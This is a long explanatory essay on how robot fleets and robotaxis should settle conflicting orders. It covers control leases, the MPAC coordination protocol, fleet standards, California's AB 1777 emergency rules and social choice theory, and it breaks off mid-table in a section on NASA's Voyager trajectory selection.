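*A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* reports a test of HORUS, a system that uses control leases. Operators wear headsets that show a miniature map of the robots and their surroundings. They can send a robot to a point on the map or steer it themselves. Each operator sees free robots in white, their own in green and those held by others in red. All operators have equal priority, and the first active one to claim a robot keeps it unless they stop using it, in which case someone else can take it.

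The researchers had 36 people work in pairs. Each pair controlled three simulated wheeled robots and had 10 minutes to find as many of the 10 markers hidden in a building as they could. They did this twice, once in an office and once in a hospital, using a different workspace mode each time. In the shared mode, both people stood in the same room and saw the same map in the same place. In the private mode, they were in separate rooms with their own copies of the map and could not talk to each other. The researchers varied the order of the modes and buildings between pairs.

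| Average result | Shared workspace | Private workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Markers found per pair | 3.94 | 4.22 |
| Usability score | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Workload score | 3.38 | 3.34 |
| Rating of collaboration | 5.29 | 4.09 |
| Rating of how clear it was who controlled a robot | 5.31 | 4.72 |

Only the difference in the overall collaboration rating was statistically significant. Participants also found it easier to follow their partner's actions and hand over robots in the shared mode, and 27 of the 33 who expressed a view thought this mode made collaboration easier. Pairs found an average of 4.89 markers in their second trial, up from 3.28 in their first, so practice seems to have mattered more than the choice of workspace.

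The study does not show that the two modes are equally effective. Results varied a lot between pairs, so a study of 18 pairs could easily miss a real difference of one marker. It is also unclear how much of the better collaboration came from the shared map, because people using it could also talk to each other. Letting people talk in both modes would help separate the two effects.

The study provides even less evidence about the leases. The researchers report that the leases prevented two people from controlling the same robot at once, which is evidence that the software worked. But both modes used leases, so there was no comparison without them. They also don't report how often a lease blocked someone or how long people waited for a robot. The participants had little reason to compete for robots, since they shared a goal and had three robots between two people. A tougher test would give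 the operators competing goals and fewer robots than people, and compare groups with and without leases.

### Declaring intent before acting

Leases cover only the robots, but commanders can also compete for bays, aisles and chargers. MPAC takes a more general approach, in which participants announce their plans before acting. Each announcement gives the goal, the resources the plan will affect, its priority and how long the announcement remains valid. The coordinator compares it with other announcements and reports any overlap.

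Suppose dispatch wants bay 3 for outgoing pallets at 10:00 and restocking wants to unload a delivery there at the same time. Under MPAC's rules, the coordinator would create a conflict record with its own ID, a category, a severity and the participants. Each participant can mark the conflict as seen, accept it or dispute it. If they cannot agree, they can escalate it to a designated person, perhaps the warehouse director. The coordinator checks that whoever announces a decision has the authority to make it. Such records could also help an auditor work out what happened.

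If nobody settles the conflict before a deadline, MPAC freezes the contested resource and blocks new changes to it. The coordinator checks which resource an action would affect, so participants cannot get around the freeze by leaving out the reference to their original plan. In the warehouse, neither department could start using bay 3 until someone settled the conflict.

MPAC can either let agents make changes and report them afterwards or require them to wait for the coordinator's permission. A robot fleet should usually wait for permission. A bad edit to a file is often easy to reverse, but by the time a robot reports that it has entered an occupied aisle, the harm may already be done.

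Qian and colleagues tested the protocol with AI agents that reviewed and edited code, not with robots. In the benchmark, three agents reviewed a change that affected several parts of a program, first taking turns while a person coordinated them and then working in parallel under MPAC. The total time fell from 131.76 to 27.38 seconds, a 4.8-fold speedup. Coordination delays fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, while the time agents spent making decisions changed little, from 63.11 to 57.13 seconds.

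The researchers acknowledge that these results come from a single run of each method. Reducing coordination delays accounts for about 66 of the 104 seconds saved, and most of the rest comes from letting the agents work at the same time. The researchers did not test agents working in parallel without MPAC, so it is hard to tell how much the protocol itself contributed. The benchmark also includes nothing like the time a robot needs to brake, turn around or clear an aisle.

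In a separate demonstration, two agents planned to edit the same files, one to make a security fix and the other to tidy the code. They agreed that the security fix should go first. That was sensible, but both agents ran on the same family of language models, and neither had much to lose by waiting, whereas a manager with a truck to load might be less willing to wait.

### What fleet software does with a second order

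Developers have made opposite choices about what a busy robot should do with a new command. In *Handling Overlapping Navigation Commands in RMF*, osama-z-salah (December 2024) asked whether a new command from Open-RMF should replace the one in progress. A developer replied that the robot should drop the old command and start the new one as soon as possible. The exception is actions that are unsafe to interrupt, such as docking with a load or entering a lift, which the robot should finish before Open-RMF makes a new plan.

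This rule is reasonable for messages between a controller and a robot, because both commands come from Open-RMF, which may have found a better route. Open-RMF, or the people running it, must settle any conflict between managers before a command reaches the robot.

A VDA 5050 robot rejects a different order while one is active, so the controller has to cancel the first order and wait until the robot is idle. That may take a while, because actions the robot cannot interrupt have to finish first. Software that connects Open-RMF to such a robot would have to translate between the two approaches. The person who asked the 2024 question had built a third approach, which held the new command until the old one finished, so a robot could keep driving to a place where nobody wanted it any more.

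Neither system reliably records which person gave an order. Every VDA 5050 order contains an order number, a time stamp and the robot's manufacturer and serial number, but no field for the commander. An operator could put a manager's name in the order number or the description, but the standard does not require it. The robot expects all its orders to come from the fleet controller. The standard also leaves security to the message server, which must prevent other software from posing as the controller.

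Open-RMF can record who requested a task and when. ROS's *Class Task::Booking* includes a field for each, and developers added matching fields to Open-RMF's task messages in June 2023, according to ROS's *rmf_api_msgs*. But both fields are optional, and a requester's identifier is only useful if something has checked it. Each task request also needs a unique number, as OSRF's *Supporting a new Task in RMF* explains, but that number identifies the task, not the requester. Fleet operators who want to know whose order a robot followed should make the requester field compulsory and fill it in from the login.

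### Why freezing a robot can be dangerous

MPAC's freeze works well for files because a file can sit unchanged while people argue. But a robot that stops in a fire exit or halfway into a lift can create a new emergency. Even cutting the power can be harmful. Boston Dynamics warns that abruptly turning off Spot's motors makes it drop, and recommends letting it settle first where possible.

A safer rule would let nobody give new orders until the robot has finished any action it cannot interrupt and moved to a safe waiting place. VDA 5050 has a useful model for this, in which a robot that loses permission to be in a controlled area stops, continues or evacuates, depending on how the area is set up. If nobody has set this, the robot stops and reports an error. The right choice depends on the place, so someone should make it before a conflict arises. VDA 5050 also requires the controller to treat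 revoked permission as still in force until the robot confirms the change, so that the controller doesn't send another robot into a space the first one hasn't left.

Frequent freezes would also reduce the fleet's capacity. If 40 conflicts an hour each froze one robot for two minutes, the fleet would lose 80 of its 720 robot-minutes, or one ninth. A manager who wants bay 3 to stay empty could also exploit the freezes by disputing every plan to use it and waiting for the deadline to pass. This would give that manager something close to a veto, which the warehouse may never have intended.

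### Why leases favour whoever asks first

Leases can be unfair even when they work perfectly. Suppose the returns manager starts work ten minutes before everyone else and claims 10 of the 12 robots, leaving two for dispatch, which wants three, and restocking, which wants five. A program has an even bigger advantage because it can request a robot the instant one becomes free.

HORUS counts a robot as in use while someone has its control panel open, so a person who opens the panel to look at the robot and forgets to close it can keep everyone else from using it. That probably mattered little in a 10-minute study with a cooperative partner, but it could be a problem over an eight-hour shift.

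A maximum lease time would help, as long as the holder couldn't renew immediately while others were waiting. The warehouse could also limit how many robots each manager can hold, or require a specific job for each lease. Alternatively, the controller could collect requests for a few seconds and consider them together, so that being slightly faster no longer matters. It would then need another way to decide who gets the robots.

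## Orders that override others: police, fire crews, passengers and robotaxi companies

One way to stop a fleet from favouring whoever asks first is to rank the people who give it orders. Under precedence, a higher-ranked commander's order displaces a lower-ranked commander's, whichever arrived first. A veto, like the one the warehouse's safety lead holds, is a more limited power. Robotaxis need both precedence and vetoes. The passenger chooses the destination and the company runs the car, but a firefighter may need the car moved off a hose immediately, whatever the other two want.

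### What a ranking has to cover

Precedence is fast because the controller compares only ranks, but this means it ignores how much each order matters. Suppose a fire officer orders a robotaxi out of a lane to make unrolling a hose slightly easier, and the passenger is in labour. The car obeys the officer and takes a longer route to the hospital. The ranking is still worth having, because the officer's need is usually greater and there is rarely time to compare the two at a fire. But it should cover only orders that the officer's job requires, such as keeping a robotaxi out of a street, and not personal errands.

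Someone also has to decide what happens to an order after it is overridden. A car that turns back at a closed road could resume the trip when the road reopens, but that makes sense only if the passenger is still aboard. Because emergency orders override ordinary ones, people also have a reason to describe ordinary orders as emergencies.

### Why a veto on motion is easier to justify

Any number of people can hold a veto over a robot's motion without conflict, because stopping satisfies them all. If the warehouse's safety lead closes aisle 4 and a fire officer closes aisle 5, a robot can obey both by using aisle 6 or by standing still. Orders that direct a robot to do something can conflict even when only two people have given one each.

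A person also needs to know much less to stop a vehicle than to direct it. A passer-by who sees a child behind a reversing car knows enough to stop it, but to send it another way they would need to know that the new route is clear and that the car fits. A mistaken stop also usually does less harm, since it may delay the car a few minutes, while a bad direction may send it into a crowd. Factories put emergency stop buttons where anyone can reach them, but they don't put controls for moving the machine beside each button.

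### When stopping is the harm

Stopping a vehicle on a public road often does harm, although the argument for vetoes depends on stopping being harmless. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in the streets. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which add up to at least 53 vehicle-hours. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. Waymo later updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better.

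A car can also end up where every option breaks somebody's rule. In a December 2025 letter to state regulators, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), described robotaxis that drove too close to an emergency scene and then reported that they could not move because the responders or their equipment were too close. The responders needed the cars to leave, but leaving would have broken the cars' rule against driving near people. Someone needed the power to direct the cars out, rather than another veto, and preferably someone who could see a clear path.

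An ambulance stuck behind a stopped car raises the same problem. The case for letting someone direct the car is strongest when leaving it where it is would be dangerous, and much weaker when it would only be inconvenient.

### How California got its rules

Before 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, could punish a robotaxi company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, days after another state agency let the company Cruise run its service around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. After negotiating with the DMV, Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet. On October 2 that year, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims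 that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver.

The California Legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (AB 1777) in response to concerns about robotaxis from San Francisco's public safety officials. The governor approved it on September 27, 2024. The DMV adopted detailed regulations on April 28, 2026, and the main emergency duties began on July 1.

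AB 1777 gives powers to any "emergency response official", a term that includes dispatchers, peace officers and first responders but is not limited to them. The powers differ by job:

| Official | Can ask the company to stop or move a car | Can issue a geofence | Has a right to use the manual override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Police officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
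| Firefighter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ambulance paramedic | Yes | Yes | Not named |

The section of the law that creates these powers does not mention passengers.

### The emergency geofence

An emergency geofencing message instructs robotaxis to leave or avoid an area. It works as a veto on entry for cars outside the area. Cars already inside must leave, which is closer to a direction than a veto, although the company still chooses their route out.

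Suppose a gas main breaks, and at 3:00 a dispatcher sends the company a message naming an intersection and a duration of two hours. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area by 3:02, but the cars don't have to be out by then. A car half a mile from the leak and heading toward it at 25 miles per hour would arrive in 72 seconds, before the company's deadline to warn it.

California DMV's regulation, *Order to Adopt*, follows the statute in giving the company two minutes to issue the direction, but it sets no time by which the last car must be gone. A company whose car sat in the zone for ten minutes could therefore argue that it had met the deadline. The DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter rule, under which any car already inside the zone "must exit" and no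 more may enter.

Officials also need to arrange to send geofencing messages in advance, because the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, after an official gives notice to provide the necessary information. A small fire department that first gives notice during a wildfire may not get the information in time.

The California DMV changed its draft rule on how a geofence ends. An earlier version kept the area closed until the agency that requested the closure cleared it. In a June letter, SFMTA (2025) objected that this would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time and conflict with the statute, under which an official sets a duration and officials extend it if necessary. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department agreed with such comments and matched its wording to the statute.

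The final rule works like the expiry of a control lease. A geofence ends on its own if a busy dispatcher forgets about it, but this also happens if the dispatcher forgets to extend it while gas is still leaking. A careful company would call the sender shortly before the time runs out, although the rules do not require this.

### Thirty seconds to reach a person

The company must staff an emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each robotaxi also needs a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to a remote worker within 30 seconds. That worker must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

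The wording requires an ability to carry out the official's directions but does not quite impose a duty to obey them. The regulation is firmer about heavy driverless trucks, whose remote staff "shall follow direction given by first responders" when a detour is necessary. For robotaxis, the duty to obey comes mostly from the rest of the Vehicle Code, which makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a lawful order from a police officer, or from a firefighter who is protecting crews and equipment. Companies must certify that they have designed their cars to comply with the code, except when a departure is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. A company could cite that exception to justify refusing a dangerous order.

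The 30-second rule for answering calls addresses the worst call of the December blackout, but the regulation sets no limit on how long company staff can take to reach a disabled vehicle. SFMTA reports that San Francisco's responders have waited as long as 90 minutes. The agency also wanted companies to report each month how many calls they had answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, but the DMV relies on the companies' own certification instead.

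An official who stops a car also needs to know that it will stay stopped. San Francisco firefighters arrived at an overturned vehicle near a freeway ramp and found as many as five or six robotaxis nearby. The crew could not tell from outside whether the cars would move, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. An earlier draft of the regulations had required an indicator visible from outside, but the final version requires only one inside the cabin, showing that the self-driving system is on. This seems like a poor choice, because the power to stop a car is much less useful if officials still have to guard against it moving.

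### The manual override and the penalties

Some robotaxis have controls that let a person at the scene take over. In an emergency, the company must let police and firefighters use these controls to immobilise or move the car, and must train them to do so. This duty applies only if the car has such controls, a condition omitted from the summary in the DMV's press release. If the car has none, officials depend on the remote staff or a tow truck.

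SFMTA worries that companies will rely on the override instead of sending their own staff. It argues that police and firefighters should not have to move disabled robotaxis for the companies at public expense.

AB 1777 sets no fines. It bars the DMV from renewing a permit, reinstating it or extending its operating area unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the phone line, the voice device and the override. That certification does not cover geofencing, but the regulation lets the DMV restrict, suspend or revoke a permit for breaking any of its deployment rules, including those on geofencing. The department normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. A company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the order stays in force in the meantime.

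The restrictions can include a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person in each car. They give the DMV formal versions of the deal it struck with Cruise in 2023. A regulator is more likely to use a penalty that does not shut down the whole business. Police officers can also issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations, but these carry no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper.

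### The federal warning and the Texas rules

In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, wrote in a public letter to self-driving companies that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), some had also failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, which NHTSA called a "functional insufficiency".

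The agency planned to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Some headlines wrongly treated this date as a deadline for repairs. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the letter specified no penalties. The letter did compare the companies with human drivers, who can face fines or jail for impeding an emergency response. CBT News reports that the agency will keep using its enforcement powers.

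Many of these failures occurred because the car did not register an order, and had little to do with whose order ranked higher. A car that does not recognise a flare as a warning, for example, cannot weigh the fire crew's order against the passenger's. San Francisco's police have a similar problem during motorcades. Officers direct traffic with their voices, whistles and arm signals, but SFMTA reports that robotaxis still misunderstand them, so a motorcycle officer has to park in front of each car. A geofence avoids this problem by sending the order to the company in words, but someone must have time to send it.

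*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 21, 2026) reports that new Texas regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight after robotaxis blocked first responders. The state can revoke a licence, and a response plan can specify whom a fire crew should call. But the plan need not settle whose instruction takes priority when the crew and someone else disagree.

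Under California's statute, federal vehicle safety regulations supersede conflicting state rules. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, argues that California's design requirements, including the voice device, may intrude on federal authority. It treats geofencing as a rule of the road, which states traditionally set. If a court struck down the voice device requirement, officials could still close an area to robotaxis but might find it harder to communicate with a robotaxi at the scene.

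Complaints have continued since the California rules took effect. Trevellyan (2026) reports in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* that in September 2026 San Diego's city council called for more safeguards.

### The Waymo car that waited for police

Orders from police and firefighters usually override passengers' orders because of an emergency outside the car. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026), published on July 8, describes a case where the trouble was inside the car. Teenagers allegedly shot water-bead guns and drank while riding in a Waymo. The car contacted police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, and waited in a parking lot until they arrived.

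Before the police came, the car was subject to at least two sets of instructions. The passengers, or whoever booked the ride, had presumably chosen a destination, and Waymo had its own rules and controlled the car. Once the company had called the police, they could give orders too. The phrase "The Waymo contacted" the police is odd because a car has no authority to report a crime. The company is responsible for the call, whether software or a remote worker triggered it, because it designed the software and runs the remote operation.

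AB 1777 does little to settle whether Waymo acted properly, because it lets officials intervene but neither requires nor forbids a company to report its passengers. Like other businesses, a robotaxi company can call the police about a customer, and ride services generally reserve the right to end a trip over a passenger's behaviour. Driving passengers to a place where police will meet them is a direction rather than just a veto on going further, so it needs a better justification than ending the trip, particularly if the passengers do not know where they are going.

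Locking passengers in the car would be a much more serious step than having it wait in a parking lot, and Police1's summary mentions only the waiting. California law allows private people to arrest someone for an offence committed in their presence, but it is far from obvious how this applies to a company watching through a camera. Police have their own legal grounds for detaining people, but their power to have a car immobilised does not by itself allow them to hold whoever is inside.

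A sensible company would have the car stop somewhere safe, tell the passengers why, and leave the doors working. If the police want the passengers to stay, an officer should tell them so and take responsibility for that order.

### Hard case: police and fire crews disagree

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped on a fire hose. A firefighter asks over the voice device for the car to move forward. At the same moment, a police officer at the other end of the street phones the company and asks for the car to stay put, because residents are crossing the road ahead.

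Both callers are emergency response officials, and AB 1777 does not rank them. It also has no test of urgency that the remote worker could use to choose between their orders. The two calls may even reach different workers, one of whom stops the car while the other moves it.

The company can at least prevent that by giving one worker at a time a control lease on the car. That worker should keep the car still for a few seconds and connect the callers to each other. If the agencies have set up a unified command, its operations chief can decide. Otherwise the firefighter may climb in and use the override, so whoever is nearest to the steering wheel would decide. That might often be the right person, but the legislature never chose to give the decision to whoever is nearest.

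Two geofences cause less trouble because a car outside both can avoid both. But a car inside one may be able to leave only by driving through the other, and neither the statute nor the regulation covers this case.

### Hard case: a geofence strands a passenger

A woman is taking a robotaxi home at eleven at night when police close the area around her street for three hours. The company must direct the car to avoid the area, with no exception for passengers who live there.

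The rules do not cover what happens to her, including where the car should let her out, whether it must wait with her or whether it should take her somewhere else. She may be able to talk to someone, because the regulation requires a communication link for passengers to get help if a failure or another condition endangers them or stops the car from working properly, but the company decides what to offer. It would be reasonable to let her choose between going back and getting out at a well-lit place near the edge of the zone.

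Now suppose she is at home inside the zone, without a car, and a wildfire is approaching. The geofence that keeps robotaxis out of the firefighters' way would also stop one from collecting her. The regulation lets companies design cars to depart from traffic law for safety, but the geofence rule has no such exception. An official could avoid the problem by drawing a smaller area. Reopening a large area early is harder, because the text provides for extending a geofence but not for shortening it. A company would probably accept a cancellation from whoever sent the geofence, but a cancellation from another agency is harder to judge.

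### Hard case: an order exceeds the sender's authority

Suppose a police officer uses a geofence to keep robotaxis away from a parade the city has planned for months. AB 1777 defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The parade does not qualify, so the officer has exceeded the power the law grants.

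But the company still has only two minutes to respond, too little time to investigate what is happening on the street. The law provides no way to challenge a geofence before obeying it and no penalty for an official who misuses one. It also does not limit where an official may draw one. "Peace officers" include university police as well as sheriffs, and AB 1777 does not restrict campus officers to closing roads near campus.

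The company can more easily justify refusing an order if the sender is an impostor. Its cars must meet industry standards for defending against false commands, so it has good reason to check who sent a message. It can do this quickly if it registered the sender beforehand. Checking whether a genuine officer's order is justified is much harder.

The rules for heavy trucks come closest to a detailed answer. An officer's order to take a detour is not final if the route conflicts with legal height, length or weight limits, for example because it would take a tall driverless truck under a low bridge. The company must make sure that the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can use the route.

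A reasonable policy for robotaxi companies would treat vetoes and directions differently. A company should obey a verified official's order to stay out of an area and dispute it later, because the result is usually a detour. It should ask more questions before sending a car somewhere unusual on an official's instructions, especially with a passenger inside.

### Commanders of equal rank

Precedence settles a conflict only if one commander outranks another. It works fairly well between a fire officer and a passenger, but not when commanders have equal authority, as a fire officer and a police officer may, and as the warehouse's three managers do whenever they choose a traffic plan.

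The warehouse could rank the two managers, but the ranking would determine which plan the fleet runs. If dispatch comes first, the fleet runs plan X, which is worth 10 to dispatch and only 1 to restocking. If restocking comes first, it runs plan Y, which is worth 4 to each manager. The managers' jobs give no reason to rank one above the other. The safety lead can veto a dangerous plan but cannot choose between safe ones.

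## Choosing one plan for the whole fleet from conflicting preferences

Commanders of equal rank need a rule that turns their preferences into a single plan. Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political theory, studies many such rules. Four of the best known lead to three different plans in the warehouse.

### Four rules, three plans

Majority voting needs only each manager's ranking. Dispatch and returns both rank X first, Z second and Y third, while restocking ranks them in the opposite order. In two-way votes, X beats each of the other plans by two votes to one.

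The other three rules each use a welfare function, a formula that combines the managers' utilities into one score per plan. The utilitarian sum adds the utilities. The maximin rule takes the lowest one. The Nash product multiplies the managers' gains over what each would get without an agreement, which here is 0 because the fleet would sit idle.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
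| Majority (two-way votes won) | 2 | 0 | 1 | X |
| Utilitarian sum | 17 | 12 | 15 | X |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | 3 | Y |
| Nash product | 60 | 64 | 105 | Z |

Majority voting gives each manager an equal say. Rankings are easy to collect, and nobody has to invent numbers for how strongly they prefer a plan. But a vote counts the same whether the voter cares a little or a lot, so X would still win if it made restocking's job nearly impossible.

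Adding utilities lets a gain to one manager fully offset an equal loss to another. This is often right for departments of one company, especially if the utilities are in money, because all the gains end up in the same accounts. Independent tenants have less reason to accept it unless they can pay each other. If the utilities were thousands of dollars, dispatch could pay restocking 2.5 to accept plan X. The three managers would then have 7.5, 3.5 and 6, and each would be better off than under Z. Without the payment, restocking would get only 1 under X, even though X has the higher total.

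Maximin rests on the view that whoever does worst has the first claim to an improvement, a view that the philosopher John Rawls defended for a society's basic institutions. In the warehouse, choosing Y over Z lowers the score for dispatch by 3 and the score for returns by 1 to raise the score for restocking by 1. The rule would still choose Y if Z were worth 700 to dispatch. That seems excessive for filling shelves, though less so if a low score meant that a hospital ward ran out of medicine. A guaranteed minimum would give much of the same protection with smaller losses to the other managers. For example, if every manager must get at least 3, X is ruled out and Z has the highest total of the remaining plans.

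The mathematician John Nash proposed his product in 1950 for bargaining between two people, and others extended it to larger groups. The product changes in proportion to each utility. Moving from X to Z lowers utility by 30 percent for dispatch and about 17 percent for returns but triples it for restocking, so the product rises by three quarters. Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions. It leaves no Pareto improvement unused, treats people in identical positions alike, and gives the same result if the units of someone's utilities change or if an option that would have lost anyway is removed.

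Plan Z also improves on combining X and Y. If the managers tossed a coin between X and Y, or ran each for half the month, they would average 7, 2.5 and 5. Z gives dispatch and returns the same and restocking slightly more, without the trouble of changing all the aisles.

### When one manager's numbers get bigger

Suppose restocking triples all its reported utilities. The sums become 19 for X, 20 for Y and 21 for Z, so Z wins. If restocking multiplies them by five instead, the sums are 21, 28 and 27, and Y wins. X wins when the multiplier is below 2, Z when it is between 2 and 4, and Y when it is above 4. Restocking need not be lying, since it might count in pallets while the others count in truckloads.

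Maximin also depends on scale, sometimes perversely. It selects Z when restocking's numbers are tripled, but X, the plan restocking likes least, when they are multiplied by six. This is because restocking then appears so well off that the rule protects returns instead.

Multiplying one manager's utilities by five doesn't change the Nash choice, because it multiplies all three products by five. But the choice does depend on the zero point. Suppose that without an agreement the fleet would keep running an old plan, worth 5 to dispatch, 0 to restocking and 4 to returns, rather than stand idle. Dispatch would then refuse Y. The gains from X would be 5, 1 and 2, with a product of 10, and the gains from Z would be 2, 3 and 1, with a product of 6, so X would win. A manager who would lose less if talks failed gets a better deal, which is realistic about bargaining but not obviously fair.

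The trouble with scale comes from the problem of comparing utilities between people. Utility is usually measured with gambles. Dispatch's 7 for plan Z means it is indifferent between getting Z for certain and taking a 70 percent chance of X with a 30 percent chance of an idle fleet. Choices between gambles fix the proportions within one manager's numbers but not the size of the unit. Summing utilities requires units that mean the same for everyone, and maximin requires comparable levels.

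An obvious remedy, rescaling each manager's scores to run from 0 to 1, gives different winners under two scales that both look neutral. If 0 is an idle fleet and 1 is each manager's favourite plan, the sums are 2.25 for X, 2.07 for Y and 2.28 for Z, so Z wins narrowly. If 0 is instead each manager's least favourite plan, X wins with 2, against 1.67 for Z and 1 for Y.

For three departments of one company, the best approach is probably to convert each plan's effects into money or minutes of delay and add them up. Independent tenants may never agree on a common measure, so the Nash product suits them better, provided they can agree on what happens if they reach no deal.

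### Harsanyi's case for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for weighted sums. He assumed that each member of a group has consistent preferences over gambles, that the group's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. From this he proved that the group must rank its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

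The last assumption is stronger than it looks. In a chapter of *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (1977), edited by Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, James Dyer and Ralph Miles discuss an example in which two science teams have instruments on one space mission. In the first gamble, exactly one instrument works, and a coin toss determines which. In the second, the coin toss determines whether both work or both fail. Each team has a 50 percent chance of success either way, so a weighted sum gives both gambles the same score. Some theorists would prefer the second gamble because the teams always get equal outcomes. Dyer and Miles thought a project manager would more likely prefer the first, which guarantees some data.

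The manager's preference for at least one success is a weaker objection than the one about equality. It is an interest of the space agency, which could count as another principal with its own utility in the sum. A preference for equal outcomes is harder to include because it belongs to none of the teams.

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and each of the three traffic plans wins under some weights. If dispatch and returns each have a weight of 1, X wins when restocking also has 1, Z wins when it has 3, and Y wins when it has 5. The theorem is more useful for testing consistency. A controller that gives restocking a weight of 3 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, when nobody's authority or way of measuring utility has changed, is not following any single weighted sum.

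### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Rankings avoid the problem of comparing utilities, but they bring another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It produces a consistent group ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
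- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

In *Impossible by design?*, McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017) raise the theorem as a problem for engineering teams, whose members may disagree but must settle on one design.

Majority voting fails the consistency condition. Suppose dispatch ranked the plans X, Z, Y, restocking ranked them Y, X, Z, and returns ranked them Z, Y, X. Then X would beat Z, Z would beat Y, and Y would beat X, each by two votes to one. If the managers voted on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the third plan would always win, so whoever set the order of the votes could decide which plan was chosen.

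Giving one manager precedence over the others avoids such cycles but makes that manager a dictator in Arrow's sense. Allan Gibbard later proved a related theorem about voters who gain by misreporting their preferences.

Voting can still be useful, because Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and many combinations cause no trouble. With three managers and strict rankings, a cycle can occur only if each plan is somebody's last choice. Nobody in the warehouse ranks Z last, so no cycle undermines the vote for X. The warehouse still needs a written rule for resolving cycles, because another set of plans may produce a cycle.

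The utilitarian sum avoids Arrow's result because it uses how much each manager gains, measured on a common scale, which rankings leave out. Knowing how strongly each manager prefers a plan is not enough if those strengths can't be compared between managers. The Nash product doesn't need such comparisons because it treats one outcome, the failure to agree, differently from the rest.

### How NASA's scientists chose a route

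In 1973, scientists on NASA's Mariner Jupiter/Saturn 1977 project, which later flew as Voyager, had to choose one pair of routes for all of them to share. The two spacecraft would fly past both planets, and their routes would determine what each instrument could observe. *An Actual Application of Collective Choice Theory to the Selection of Trajectories* (Dyer and Miles, 1976) describes how about 80 scientists in 11 teams made the choice. Ten teams evaluated the routes, because NASA had not yet selected the eleventh.

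The project manager formally had the final say. But the scientists who flew instruments on such missions also testified to Congress in support of them, so he had good reason to keep the scientists happy. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the project, worked with the science teams to produce 32 pairs of trajectories. The teams could suggest trajectories, and each had at least one pair on the list that it considered very good.

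The teams had about a month to evaluate the pairs. Each team first ranked all 32. Then, to put numbers on its preferences, it stated for each pair the probability *p* at which it would be indifferent between getting that pair for certain and taking a gamble that gave its favourite pair with probability *p* and its least favourite otherwise.

This put every team's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale didn't show whether a team's least favourite pair was a minor disappointment or a disaster. The analysts therefore asked about another gamble, between the team's favourite pair and a mission that returned no data. They called the failed mission the "Atlantic Ocean Special" after Mariner 8, which had fallen into the Atlantic. If a team was indifferent between its least favourite pair and a gamble with probability *q* of its favourite, that least favourite pair had a utility of *q*.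 Any other pair had a utility of *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

The answers varied widely. The planetary radio astronomy team gave its least favourite pair 0.101, while the cosmic ray team gave its least favourite 0.80, so a pair with a *p* of 0.5 would have scored 0.90 for the cosmic ray team. According to the chapter in Bell and colleagues, several teams were extremely averse to risk because this might be their only chance to take part in a planetary mission. Teams could have given very low values to gain influence. When the analysts multiplied utilities, choosing radio astronomy's worst pair instead of its favourite cut the score by about 90%, compared with 20% for the cosmic ray team. Dyer and Miles concluded that asking the teams about the failed mission had probably been a mistake.

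The analysts compared nine rules. One added up the teams' ranks. Six added utilities, combining three scales with two sets of weights. The scales used the teams' own answers, or set each team's least favourite pair to 0, or set it to 0.6 or 0.8 according to the project scientist's judgement. The weights were either equal or doubled for teams whose work depended mainly on the planetary encounters. The last two rules multiplied utilities, once on the teams' own scales and once on the project scientist's. Five of the nine show how the leading pairs fared:

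| Rule | Pair 26 | Pair 29 | Pair 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ranks | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Equal-weight sum, teams' own scales | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
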